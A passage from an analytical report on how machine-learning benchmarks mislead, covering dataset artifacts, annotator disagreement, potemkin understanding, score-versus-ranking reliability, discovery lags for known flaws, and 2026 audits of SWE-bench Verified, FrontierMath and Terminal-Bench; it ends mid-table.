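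The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues rules out that these patterns are noise the network memorised. It does not show that the patterns are characteristic of dogs and cats rather than of the dataset, because the test photographs came from the same source as the training ones. The blue padding around PASCAL VOC's aeroplanes could have passed a similar test. Not all adversarial examples depend on such patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues accept. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls those that exploit a blind spot in one particular network "adversarial bugs".

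*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) adds a third category to signal and noise, the artifact, which helps prediction but comes partly from the method of observation. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light source is, but there was no flare in the scene. An annotation artifact, by contrast, comes from the people who made the data. People cannot identify artifacts just by asking whether a cue makes sense to them, because some real features are invisible to people, such as the colour contrasts that some birds see in each other's plumage. Whether something counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, which are part of the intended image in that film.

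Buckner connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain time or blue after it. Every green emerald observed before then supports "all emeralds are grue" as much as "all emeralds are green", so something other than the observations has to favour "green". The network that had to tell stars from moons faced a similar problem, because its training pictures fitted a rule based on position as well as one based on shape.

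Buckner proposes two tests for artifacts. The first is to see whether different methods find the same feature. This can expose an artifact of a particular network, but exposing one in the data requires data collected elsewhere, because many kinds of network trained on the same horse pictures could learn to use the source tag. The second test is to change the feature and see whether anything else changes. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer, but it would not change anything about the car.

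A real feature of the input can still be the wrong one for the task. An elephant's skin texture is part of the elephant, and the word "nobody" affects what a sentence means, so a model that relies on either is using genuine information. It goes wrong only when someone needs it to recognise an animal's outline or compare a sentence with its premise, and the texture or the word points to a different answer.

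### Labels on which people disagree

Ilyas and colleagues' objection concerns the cues, but the labels can also be disputed. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied people's judgements on language-inference pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI (listed in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, 2020). Very often, collecting more ratings did not reveal one clear answer, as it should have if the disagreements were only careless mistakes. The disagreement also persisted when they varied how much context people saw.

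*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) identifies ten sources of disagreement, which fall under unclear sentences, vague instructions and annotator behaviour. For example, careful annotators may differ over whether "technological advances" implies advances in electronics.

SNLI's rule of taking the majority label hides disagreement among annotators. If three of five workers choose neutral and two choose entailment, a model that answers entailment is marked wrong. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski proposed that models predict the full distribution of judgements, in this case 60% neutral and 40% entailment. They found that the models of the time were uncertain about different things than people were. According to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), most research still assumes a single true label.

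Disagreement over labels makes some of the evidence for shortcuts less certain. A few of the models' errors on SNLI's Hard examples may have been reasonable answers to ambiguous pairs. But disagreement about how two sentences are related doesn't explain why one of them alone would reveal the label. It also matters little for HANS, where the sentences were clear enough for three linguists to average 97% accuracy.

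### Tests that are valid only for people

A benchmark with undisputed labels can still be a poor test for models if they can pass it without the intended ability, even though people can't. In VQA, for example, people needed the pictures to answer the questions much more than models did.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why short exams usually work for people. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku. People misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways, so a few good questions can catch them all. Let f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and Fₕ the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is then a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which this holds:

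if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The guarantee covers only Fₕ, the interpretations a person might have. A language model may have an interpretation outside Fₕ that gives the right answers on S and wrong ones elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin's fake villages. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that fitted it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

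"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how well they used the concepts they had defined correctly. For recognising examples, the published rate is scaled so that guessing scores 1, so the actual share of errors is half the published rate.

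| Task | Published failure rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

A definition may be too easy a test, since students often memorise definitions, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tried stricter keystones that required several correct answers about examples as well. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to get the next ten such questions right.

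Mancoridis and colleagues also had models write examples of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge them. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. In a third experiment, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote related questions, answered them and graded the answers. Their grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The published scale doubles these rates, to 0.22 and 0.62. The researchers call the result of the third experiment a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its own mistakes. But that holds only if every inconsistency comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some may be slips in calculation or reading.

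The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that nobody who understood the concepts would make such errors, but they support this with selected examples rather than people's scores on the same tasks. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well fail to spot it in a long post about a family quarrel. The models tested are also old by now, so their rates are a poor guide to the rates for models in late 2026. But the argument about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. Each new model may misunderstand concepts in new ways, so evidence that an exam works for people, or for last year's models, doesn't establish that it works for the next one.

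## Whether progress on flawed benchmarks was real

Scores on SNLI, SQuAD, ImageNet and similar benchmarks rose for years, partly because models learned shortcuts. Whether the rise was real progress depends on what people claim it shows. One possible claim is that the scores are accurate, so a model with 80% on a reading test could answer about 80% of questions that require reading. A weaker claim is that the ranking is right, so the model with the higher score is the better reader. A third is that the winning methods were worth having because they also work on other data.

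Shortcuts distort a benchmark's scores more than its ranking of models. Suppose one model can answer 50 of 100 questions without using an artifact and another can answer 60, and the artifact lets each model answer half of its remaining questions correctly. They then score 75 and 80. Both scores are far too high, but the better model is still ahead. The order changes only if the weaker model is sufficiently better at using the artifact. If it could use the artifact to answer 80% of its remaining questions, it would score 90 to the other model's 80.

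Gains on a flawed benchmark have sometimes held up on another test and sometimes not. The five models that Tu and colleagues trained on MultiNLI ranked in the same order on HANS as on MultiNLI, although their HANS scores were much lower. On the Story Cloze Test, the best published system scored higher than a classifier that saw only the endings, but it scored lower than that classifier on the rewritten stories of Sharma and colleagues.

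Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that critics and defenders of benchmarks often have different uses in mind. A policy researcher needs an accurate score to know whether a system is ready for use, while a machine-learning researcher usually needs only a correct ranking to know which method to develop further.

### New test pictures for old models

A ranking could be wrong even without shortcuts, because researchers used the same test pictures for years. By keeping whatever raised the score, they may have fitted their models to those particular pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10:

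1. They took new pictures from the original sources. For ImageNet this was Flickr, and for CIFAR-10 it was a larger collection called Tiny Images.
2. They repeated the original labelling. Workers on Mechanical Turk picked out the ImageNet pictures that matched a label, and two of the researchers did the work of CIFAR-10's student labellers.
3. They drew 10,000 of the resulting pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.
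4. They ran models from about a decade of research on the old and the new pictures.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of the study, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), covered only CIFAR-10 and found drops of 4 to 10 points. The table gives accuracies in percent for some of the models.

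| Test | Model | Old pictures | New pictures | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
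| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

ImageNet scores were poor estimates of accuracy on slightly different pictures, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. The best model had the right label among its top five guesses for 96% of the original test pictures and 90% of the new ones. Recht and colleagues equate that drop with about five years of progress, which casts doubt on claims that such models had reached human accuracy.

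### Why overfitting is an unlikely explanation

Three things could make the measured error R̂ higher on the new test. The old test could have underestimated the expected error R because of reuse, the new pictures could be harder, or chance could have played a part:

R̂(new) − R̂(old) = [R(old) − R̂(old)] + [R(new) − R(old)] + [R̂(new) − R(new)]

Chance is too small to matter here, since 10,000 pictures give an accuracy to within about one point. To separate reuse from difficulty, Recht and colleagues compared many models. A straight line describes the accuracies well:

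ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A gain of ten points on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of about eleven on the new one. Later models came from more years of tuning on the same pictures, so if that tuning had produced their higher scores, the gains would have shrunk or disappeared on new pictures.

One could object that a model with very few errors has little to lose when the pictures get harder, so the slope would be above 1 anyway. A simple model that Recht and colleagues suggest for the straight lines helps to answer this. Each picture has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the probability of a right answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ converts a z-score into a proportion. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

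accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

Each accuracy can be converted back into a z-score, which falls equally for all classifiers when every picture becomes harder by the same amount. The best CIFAR-10 network, which is also the newest, fell from 2.144 (98.4% accuracy) to 1.695 (95.5%), a loss of 0.45. Random features, the oldest method in the table, lost the same amount, falling from 1.063 to 0.616. On ImageNet, PNASNet lost 0.36 and AlexNet lost 0.31. This small difference could come from slight overfitting, or the new pictures could vary more in difficulty.

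Recht and colleagues also showed how easily the difficulty of a test can change. They made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same Flickr pictures, all with correct labels. The versions differed only in how many workers had picked each picture as an example of its label.

| How they chose the pictures | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
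| To match the old test | 73% | −11.8 |
| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 |

This choice changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the full range among the tested convolutional networks that beat AlexNet. It doesn't fully explain the drop, because workers had selected the old test pictures about as often (71%) as those in the matched version. But only about ten workers judged each picture, so these rates are rough and the two sets may have been less closely matched than they appear.

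Some overfitting could still have gone undetected. If reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the line would look the same, though the models would still be ranked correctly.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why years of reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect have followed a known method for protecting competitions, in which a new score is revealed only when it clearly beats the previous best, so competitors learn little about the test set. Or the models may have been too similar for anyone to find one that happened to suit the test pictures. Picking the luckiest of many similar models raises the score only slightly. If a thousand models all had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent errors, the luckiest would score only about 0.6 percentage points above its true accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 standard test pictures.

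However, the new pictures can't reveal most shortcuts. They came from the same websites and were selected under the same instructions, so they still showed people holding up the tench for the camera. A network that recognized tench by fingers against a green background could keep its place in the ranking.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern on tests that differed more from the training data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test data with its accuracy on shifted data. They first converted the accuracies into z-scores because this made the lines straighter. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

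| Trained on | Shifted test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New pictures from Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes taken from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite photographs | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap pictures, after training on ImageNet | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap pictures only | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

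For CIFAR-10, accuracy on shifted data rose linearly with accuracy on the original test set, and more training data, longer training or different settings did not change that relationship. Scores on shifted data were usually lower, often by a lot, so the relationship supports the benchmark's ranking of models but not its scores as estimates of how accurate they will be on such data.

The pattern did not hold when models had to recognise tumours in images of tissue from breast cancer patients. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so a model may have learned those differences, much as networks learned the hospital markers on X-rays. The variation remained after averaging ten training runs of each model, so random differences between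 runs do not fully explain it.

Even when R² is very high, models with nearly equal scores can change places, as PNASNet and NASNet did on the new ImageNet pictures. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), which collected new labels for the old test pictures, reports a strong link between accuracy on the old and new labels for the lower-scoring half of the models, but a weaker one among the best. Several of the best models agreed with the new labels more often than the old labels did. At the top, the ranking depended partly on which model reproduced the mistakes in the old labels.

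### Rankings as the main product

Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. In an article on his book, he calls model rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He accepts that absolute scores don't carry over, even between similar datasets. According to textbook statistics, researchers should have locked the test sets away, but they put them on the internet and the rankings still held up. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

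His best evidence about methods is ImageNot, a dataset that Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt built in 2024 from noisy web pictures. They made it as different from ImageNet as they could, apart from its size. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The rebuilt tests had compared models already trained on ImageNet. Here each design was trained from scratch on ImageNot, so a better result can't come from an artifact found only in ImageNet's pictures. Recht and colleagues cite a similar finding by Kornblith and colleagues, in which networks with better ImageNet scores usually also did better after retraining on other image datasets.

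This evidence covers only designs that became well known through ImageNet, so it can't show whether ImageNet led researchers to abandon other designs that would have been better for different purposes. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can favour some kinds of models and hold back the development of others.

Hardt also limits the defence to the ImageNet years. Those models had all trained on the same data, whereas nobody outside the company that built a language model knows how much of its training data resembled the test. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because more of its training data did. He suggests giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

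Combining many tasks into one ranking adds another problem. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can change the order at the top. An invented example with five tasks shows how this happens when a benchmark averages each model's rank:

| | Tasks 1 to 3 | Tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, without C | 1st | 2nd | 1.4 |
| B, without C | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
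| A, with C | 1st | 3rd | 1.8 |
| B, with C | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 2.6 |

Model A leads model B until someone adds model C, the weakest of the three. B then leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks would avoid this, but, as *The Benchmark Lottery* points out, one very bad result can then drag down the average of a model that does well on everything else.

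### When a better score means a worse model

Accuracy on shifted data can also fall as benchmark accuracy rises. Suppose the intended cue gives the right label 90% of the time on both, and a shortcut gives it 95% of the time on the benchmark but only 50% on the shifted data. The benchmark then ranks a model that relies on the shortcut above one that relies on the intended cue, even though the first model scores 50% on the shifted data and the second scores 90%.

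Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse on shifted data. They add that many studies of shifted data select models by their ordinary accuracy. Those studies would miss the models that do best on shifted data, and therefore the reversal. In a milder example from Hermann and colleagues' work on texture, changes to training made ResNet-50 less accurate on ImageNet but more accurate on sketches.

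Teney and colleagues show that reversals happen, but not that they are common. Their result is compatible with that of Miller and colleagues. When models differ greatly in general ability, the better ones tend to do better everywhere, but the use of a shortcut can decide the order among models of similar ability.

### Benchmarks and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared models' benchmark results with their performance on the kind of work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. People graded the models' work by the standards Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported an average of 65% for both leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The two were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

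In November, Epoch tested their successors. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but on the work tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

The index missed this difference but did not reverse the ranking. The sample is also small. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so a 17-point difference in the average amounts to less than full marks on two tasks. Still, the result shows why a tie on a combined index is weak evidence that two models are equally useful. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, in the earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra had the higher overall index and set a record in mathematics, while Fable 5.1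 was ahead in software engineering. Real work may need those abilities in different proportions.

Hong, Burnham and Bye argue that high benchmark scores may also fail to carry over to work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the test. But AI agents have also improved greatly on real work graded by people. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges find an agent's completed freelance project at least as good as a paid professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, though better software around the model may account for part of the gain.

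### Old failures and newer models

People can also underestimate progress by citing the failures of old models as if they applied to new ones. Samuel Bowman, who had led the work on SNLI, warned against this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021). One of his examples was Jia and Liang's finding that sentences added to the test passages misled the SQuAD models of 2017. Researchers kept citing it as a fact about language models in general, although later models handled the same sentences much better. Bowman argued that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave people less prepared for the effects of more capable systems.

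In image recognition, later models overcame a weakness of earlier ones. On shuffled pictures from Burgert and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy, while CLIP held up as well as people did. The older network's weakness was therefore not common to all image models.

Each generation of models, by contrast, has been able to answer questions about pictures without seeing them. Agrawal and colleagues' question-only model did this in 2015, and the leading models that Asadi and colleagues tested ten years later did it on newer benchmarks. The 2015 model had learned which answers were common in one dataset. The later models were more capable, so they could also draw on general knowledge and on clues in the answer options.

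## How long it took to discover the flaws

Researchers exposed many of the flaws in the older benchmarks about a year after release, but some took much longer to find. The delay depends on what counts as the discovery, because someone may publish the first evidence of a flaw well before anyone demonstrates it clearly. People may go on using the benchmark for years after that.

SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, came out in June 2016. In March 2017 (9 months after release), Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe argued that answer type and shared words were enough to answer many of the questions. In July 2017 (13 months), Jia and Liang used their added sentences to demonstrate that leading models relied on such patterns. The second version, which included questions with no answer, followed in June 2018 (24 months). The discovery lag is the time from release to the first published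 demonstration, which for SQuAD is 13 months.

### Ten lags

The table below is original to this report. It dates each paper by the month it first appeared, often as a preprint (a version posted online before peer review).

| Benchmark | Flaw | Released | Demonstrated | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA | Questions give away answers | May 2015 | In the same paper | 0 |
| HotpotQA | One paragraph is often enough | September 2018 | April 2019 | 7 |
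| Story Cloze | Endings give away the answer | April 2016 | February 2017 | 10 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses give away the label | April 2017 | March 2018 | 11 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | One sentence is usually enough | June 2015 | June 2016 | 12 |
| SQuAD | Answer type and similar words are often enough | June 2016 | July 2017 | 13 |
| Argument Reasoning Comprehension | Warrants give away the answer | August 2017 | July 2019 | 23 |
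| SNLI | Hypotheses give away the label | August 2015 | March 2018 | 31 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | Source tag on horse pictures | Mid-2007 | December 2015 | about 102 |
| ImageNet | Texture is often enough | June 2009 | November 2018 | 113 |

The median lag is 12.5 months, halfway between those for CNN/Daily Mail and SQuAD. The two image benchmarks raise the mean to about 32 months.

Some of these dates are debatable. For HotpotQA, the table uses a paper by Jifan Chen and Greg Durrett, who showed that programs limited to one sentence at a time could answer many of the questions. Min and colleagues published more detailed results two months later. For the horse tag, the table uses an earlier conference paper by some of the researchers who wrote the better-known 2019 article. Using the later paper in both cases would not change the median.

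The discovery of VQA's flaw is harder to date. Its makers published the high question-only score, but they took people's low score without the pictures as a sign that the pictures were critical. If Goyal and colleagues' paper of December 2016 was the first to demonstrate the flaw, the lag is 19 months and the median for all ten benchmarks rises to 16 months.

### What the median leaves out

This table includes only benchmarks in which somebody has found a flaw. Suppose ten other benchmarks from the same years have equally serious flaws that nobody has noticed. The shortest of their lags would already be about eight years and still growing, so the median for all twenty would be at least eight years instead of one. Nobody knows how many such benchmarks exist, so the median of 12.5 months describes only the flaws that researchers found and can't be used to predict how long a new flaw will stay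 hidden.

The table also stops in 2019, which favours short lags among the newer benchmarks. HotpotQA came out in September 2018, so it could be included only if its lag was about a year or less.

The ten lags are not independent either. Gururangan and colleagues exposed the flaws in SNLI and MultiNLI in one paper, using the same method. The lag was 31 months for SNLI and 11 months for MultiNLI only because SNLI was 20 months older.

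A benchmark can also have several flaws that are discovered at different times. In February 2019, 22 months after MultiNLI's release and 11 months after the hypothesis-only result, McCoy and colleagues showed that models trained on it relied on word overlap. In May 2019, 45 months after SNLI's release, Feng and colleagues found its cue that combined the hypothesis with the last noun of the premise. Repairing one flaw in a benchmark may therefore leave others that are harder to find.

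### Text, images and the tools to test them

The seven text benchmarks in the table have a median lag of 12 months, while the two image benchmarks have lags of more than eight years. Two cases are too few to show that flaws in images are harder to see, and researchers have exposed other image shortcuts quickly. DeGrave and colleagues, for example, published their results on COVID-19 X-rays in 2021, within about a year and a half of the start of the pandemic.

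A better explanation is that researchers did not yet have some of the tools they later used to expose the two older flaws. The method that traced a classifier's score back to the pixels appeared in July 2015, and its inventors reported the horse tag five months later. Geirhos and colleagues made their cue-conflict pictures with style transfer, which dates from August 2015, and tested networks that had become standard only after 2012. The lag for ImageNet is 39 months instead of 113 if it is counted from the arrival of style transfer.

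SNLI's flaw, by contrast, could have been found with existing methods. Tsuchiya exposed it with naive Bayes, which was decades old. Removing part of the input was also an existing technique, as VQA had reported a question-only baseline three months before SNLI came out. Anyone could have run the same control on SNLI the day it was released, in very little time on an ordinary computer, but no one published the result for 31 months.

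| Benchmark | Lag from release | Lag from the arrival of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | about 102 months | 5 months |
| ImageNet | 113 months | 39 months |
| SNLI | 31 months | 31 months |

This comparison somewhat favors the image researchers, who could have found these flaws without the new tools. About a fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, so someone looking through them could have noticed it, covered it up and tested a classifier again. Researchers could also have tested networks on outlines or drawings before style transfer existed. The new tools did make the flaws much easier to find.

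### What led people to look

Researchers discovered some flaws by looking closely at the data. Chen, Bolton and Manning found the flaws in the CNN questions by reading 100 of them, which would take one or two people a few days.

Schwartz and colleagues asked whether the way Story Cloze was written had affected its style, since workers had been told to write both sensible endings and endings that spoiled the story. Roy Schwartz then worked with Gururangan on a study of SNLI and MultiNLI, whose workers had also written sentences to fit a label. The two papers appeared 13 months apart. Because the papers share an author, the method probably spread at least partly through the people who had used it, though neither paper's results prove this.

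Niven and Kao examined the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task because they were surprised that BERT did almost as well on it as untrained people. BERT had come out in October 2018, nine months before their paper. The flaw had stayed hidden partly because earlier models were not good enough to exploit it, and their low scores left little to explain.

Jia and Liang, like Min and colleagues, began with a claim about what a benchmark required and designed a test that could refute it.

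Researchers found these flaws while the benchmarks still seemed to be working. Scores were rising, the leading models were beating earlier ones, and someone who looked only at the ranking would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### From demonstration to repair

Publishing evidence of a flaw did not always change what people did. Niven and Kao included a repaired test in the same paper that demonstrated the flaw, but other repairs took longer. Sharma and colleagues published new stories for Story Cloze about 17 months after its flaw became known, and VQA's second version came 19 months after the first question-only score. *MuSiQue*, which tried to do properly what HotpotQA had attempted, appeared in August 2021, more than two years after HotpotQA's flaw was first demonstrated.

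SNLI has arguably never been retired. Researchers built harder tests but did not withdraw the original data, and Mathew still trained and tested models on it in 2026. That can be reasonable, because SNLI is now useful as an example of data with known artifacts. The continued use of HellaSwag is harder to justify, because developers still reported its scores as evidence of ability in recent technical reports, years after people began to describe its problems.

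For people who rely on benchmark scores, the delay after researchers demonstrate a flaw matters more than the delay before. A company that chose a model in 2019 by its MultiNLI score could have read about the dataset's annotation artifacts in 2018.

### The age of benchmarks with known problems

The ten cases above are famous. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample of 60 text benchmarks, most of which had appeared in at least five reports by major AI developers. A team of 23 researchers recorded, among other things, whether later papers or reports had documented a problem with each benchmark, such as leaked questions, bias or wrong labels.

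They found documented problems for 40 of the 60. Those 40 were 51.5 months old on average, compared with 30.9 months for the other 20. If age and documented problems were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time.

The 51.5 months runs from a benchmark's release to the time of the study, not to the discovery of its flaws. A seven-year-old benchmark counted as 84 months even if a critic had exposed its flaw six months after release. The problems are also of several kinds, and the annotations do not date them.

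The average lag for the 40 benchmarks with documented problems can't be more than 51.5 months, because all of those problems had been found before the study. If the other 20 have also had flaws from the start, those flaws have gone undocumented for an average of 30.9 months, about two and a half times the median in the table of ten. Either many of these newer benchmarks are sound, or the usual lag is longer than a year.

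Akhtar and colleagues can't tell why the two groups differ in age. Older benchmarks have had more time to attract critics, but their makers may also have been less careful. The label "no documented problem" covers both benchmarks that people have checked thoroughly and benchmarks that nobody has examined.

### SWE-bench Verified

Recent benchmarks often give an AI agent a task, such as repairing a program, and grade the result automatically. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the report and the program's code from before the repair. It succeeds if its revised code passes tests that it can't see.

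The first version of SWE-bench contained many tasks with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three checking each one, and in August 2024 released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Eighteen months later, in February 2026, the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for suspicion. The best score had risen only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, and it wasn't clear whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

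OpenAI then had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which was not in the problem description. A correct solution that used another name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to problems chosen because a model had trouble with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is a minimum, because the engineers did not review the other 362 problems. An agent that passed every problem except these 82 would score 83.6%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the highest an agent could reach without help from hidden information. Epoch AI, which still publishes scores on the benchmark, now labels it "Flawed". It had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

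OpenAI tested three models for leaked information about the problems by having another model prompt them, with up to 15 attempts each. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems, presumably because they had seen them in training. The prompting model had the answers and could have revealed too much, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. The results show that leaks existed, but not how many points they added to any model's score.

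OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, although it had found some milder leaks there too. Less than five months later, when SWE-Bench Pro was about ten months old, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians, in November 2024. At release it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June.

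| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Together | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the numbers of corrections and removals. The final share of flawed problems was six times the original estimate. The lag to the first announcement was 18 months for most of the problems, but shorter for the Tier 4 problems, which came later.

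People had found individual errors before the full review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three that Epoch fixed in January 2026. One was in a public example that several models had solved correctly as written, getting an answer Epoch had not intended. Such a mistake is easy to overlook in hard mathematics, because a model that disagrees with the answer key is usually wrong. Disagreement is a useful warning only once the model is often right.

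Keeping most problems private may also have delayed the discovery. Privacy makes it harder for the questions to leak into training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. OpenAI was an exception, with access to all but 50 of the 300 questions it had commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

Mantell and Stewart report that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. The errors had made the models seem worse at mathematics than they were. Before the review, Epoch had estimated from repeated runs that the models of the time could solve less than 70% of the problems. The errors were probably responsible for part of that apparent limit.

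### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task, according to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, and the benchmark's makers also used language models to look for problems. Users still filed more than 50 defect reports within months of the benchmark's release.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined these reports with records of agents' attempts and had AI agents examine every task, with people making the final decisions. The team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as Terminal-Bench 2.1. An earlier audit had flagged 11 of the 28, public reports had led to 5 fixes, and 14 were new (two tasks appear in more than one group).

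In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task's tests required a database file to stay unchanged, but this wasn't in the instructions. Eight tasks didn't provide enough memory, time or other resources. Twelve depended on something outside the benchmark, such as a website or a piece of software, that had changed after the benchmark's release. Some tasks had more than one fault.

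For those 12 tasks, the discovery lag should start when the outside change happened, rather than at the benchmark's release, as it usually does. If a website closes a year after release and a user reports the broken task the next day, the lag from release is a year, but the fault existed for only one day. Release is the right starting point for SNLI because its artifacts were in the data from the beginning.

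The repairs raised some agents' scores by more than ten points. The ranking of 19 agents changed little, with a correlation of 0.958 between the two versions, though some agents moved by up to three places. As with the new ImageNet test, the ranking was much more reliable than the scores.

### Wrong keys, leaks and shortcuts

Most of the faults found in 2026 were not shortcuts, so their lags don't continue the earlier table. They also affect scores differently.

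| Fault | Usual effect on the score | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
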